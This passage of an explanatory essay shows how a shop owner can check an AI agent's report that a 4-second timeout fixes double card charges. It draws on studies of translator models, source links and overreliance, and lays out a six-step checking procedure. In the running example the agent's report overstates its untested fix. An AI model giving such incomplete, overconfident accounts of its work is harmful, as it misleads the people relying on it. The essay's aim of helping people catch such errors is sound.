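To avoid this loss, Kim and Lee divide the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, which they call a translator, rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. The solver's solutions were correct for 57.0% of the test problems, and the translated solutions were correct for 56.9%. With their own version of the older method, the figure was 22.3%.

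Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver, even if that answer is wrong. By this measure, 99.8% of the translations were faithful. A faithful translator could turn "A 4-second limit solves the problem" into a clear argument for the same false claim. In the ideal version of their game, though, the checker would reject that argument because it rejects every wrong solution. The shop's owner needs an explanation that keeps the agent's claim but makes its weakness easy to see.

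Neither method can do this for the shop yet. Both trained the models on school problems with known answers, but nobody knows the correct answer for the double charges. Kim and Lee also used small, old models and didn't test the translations on people.

Asking for sources is a simpler approach. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, adding links to a wrong answer without an explanation reduced agreement with it from 78.2% to 68.2%. Links also increased agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4%, so they hadn't just made people more suspicious. When a wrong answer came with both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%, so the explanation cancelled most of the benefit.

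Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful to begin with. Even they got the answer wrong almost two thirds of the time, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

A model's output can also include how uncertain the model is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) cites several studies in which expressing uncertainty reduced people's reliance on a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that explaining the uncertainty may help by drawing attention to inconsistencies in the output.

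Reducing people's reliance on AI is useful only if they still accept its right answers. Palod and colleagues cite a study in which several remedies reduced overreliance but did not preserve acceptance of right answers. A general warning that AI can make mistakes applies equally to every sentence in the agent's report. A specific statement such as "I tested one answer that took 3 seconds and none that took longer" is much more useful, because the owner then knows where to look.

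### A checking procedure

The owner can check the agent's report and its explanation in six steps. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for the individual steps varies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Predict a number before looking | Researchers have tested a similar step |
| Recompute one case by hand | None, but it is sensible practice |
| Trace each claim to its source | Kim and colleagues tested web links |
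| Have a second model look for omissions | Mostly anecdotes, plus one small test of a related method |
| Explain it back without the text | Rozenblit and Keil tested it with everyday devices |
| Decide what would change the decision | None, but it is sensible practice |

Before opening the explanation, the owner writes down a guess, as with the slider on the web page. If the guess is 150 double charges a day and the explanation implies none, the owner has a reason to ask what happened to those 150, even though the guess is also wrong.

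*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in which people made decisions about nutrition using AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. In one version, people had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion. In the others, they had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced overreliance compared with just showing an explanation, though people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best.

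Next, the owner works through one case by hand, preferably one the agent didn't test. Suppose an answer takes 5 seconds and the limit is 4:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The program sends the request, and the server charges the card soon afterwards |
| 4 seconds | The program gives up waiting and sends the request again |
| 5 seconds | The first answer arrives, too late to stop the second charge |

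This needs no data, and it disproves the claim that a 4-second limit stops the double charges. To find out that 100 double charges a day remain, the owner also needs the share of late answers from the server's records.

People often skip this kind of arithmetic even when the numbers are in front of them. In one wrong answer, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which works out to just under half. People were more suspicious of explanations that contradicted themselves like this, but they still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues didn't ask anyone to redo the calculation, so their experiment can't show how much that would have helped.

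The owner then looks for the evidence behind each claim.

| Claim in the explanation | Where to look | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit is 2 seconds | The program's settings | True |
| The server charges the card even when its answer is late | The server's records | True |
| With a 4-second limit and a 3-second answer, the program didn't send the request again | The agent's log | True |
| A 4-second limit stops the double charges | The answer times in the server's records | False |

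Three of the four claims are true, so an owner who checks one at random has a 1 in 4 chance of picking the false one. It makes sense to start with the claim the decision depends on. The owner should also open the records personally, because a model can cite a real source that doesn't support its claim. For example, the agent's test is real, but it only shows that the new limit works when an answer takes 3 seconds.

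A second model can look for things the owner wouldn't think to check. If it gets only the report and the explanation, it will probably find nothing wrong, because both make the same mistake. It needs the records as well:

> Here are an agent's report, an explanation of it and the payment server's records. List anything in the report or the records that matters to the owner's decision but is missing from the explanation. Then give the strongest arguments for and against the claim that a 4-second limit stops the double charges. Cite the sentence or record behind each argument. Name any other fix the report should have considered.

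A good reply would point out that the agent tested only one answer time, that 1% of answers take longer than 4 seconds, and that a unique label would make the repeats harmless. The evidence for using a second model to find omissions is mostly anecdotal, such as the reviewer that caught Zinner's misleading table. Asking for arguments on both sides has slightly better support, because a second model also wrote those arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Using a model from a different company is sensible.

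After that, the owner closes the explanation and writes down, step by step, how one payment leads to two charges. Rozenblit and Keil's results suggest that this will reveal gaps the owner didn't notice while reading. It helps to add a question the explanation didn't cover, such as what happens when an answer takes 6 seconds. An owner who replies "Nothing, because the new limit fixed it" has learned the agent's conclusion but not how the fault works. An owner who understands the fault can see that the conclusion is wrong, because the program sends the request again and the customer pays twice.

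A false explanation can pass this step. If the explanation had given the wrong cause, such as customers clicking the button twice, the owner could repeat it perfectly and still be wrong.

Finally, the owner works out which result would change the decision. Suppose each double charge costs the shop $5 in refunds and staff time, and adding the unique label costs $2,000 once. At one double charge a day, the shop would lose $1,825 a year, slightly less than the cost of the label. At two a day, it would lose $3,650, and the label would pay for itself within the year. So the owner only needs to know whether the longer limit leaves more than about one double charge a day, not whether it leaves 80 or 120. At 100 a day, the label would pay for itself in four days, so the owner can stop checking and ask the programmer to add it.
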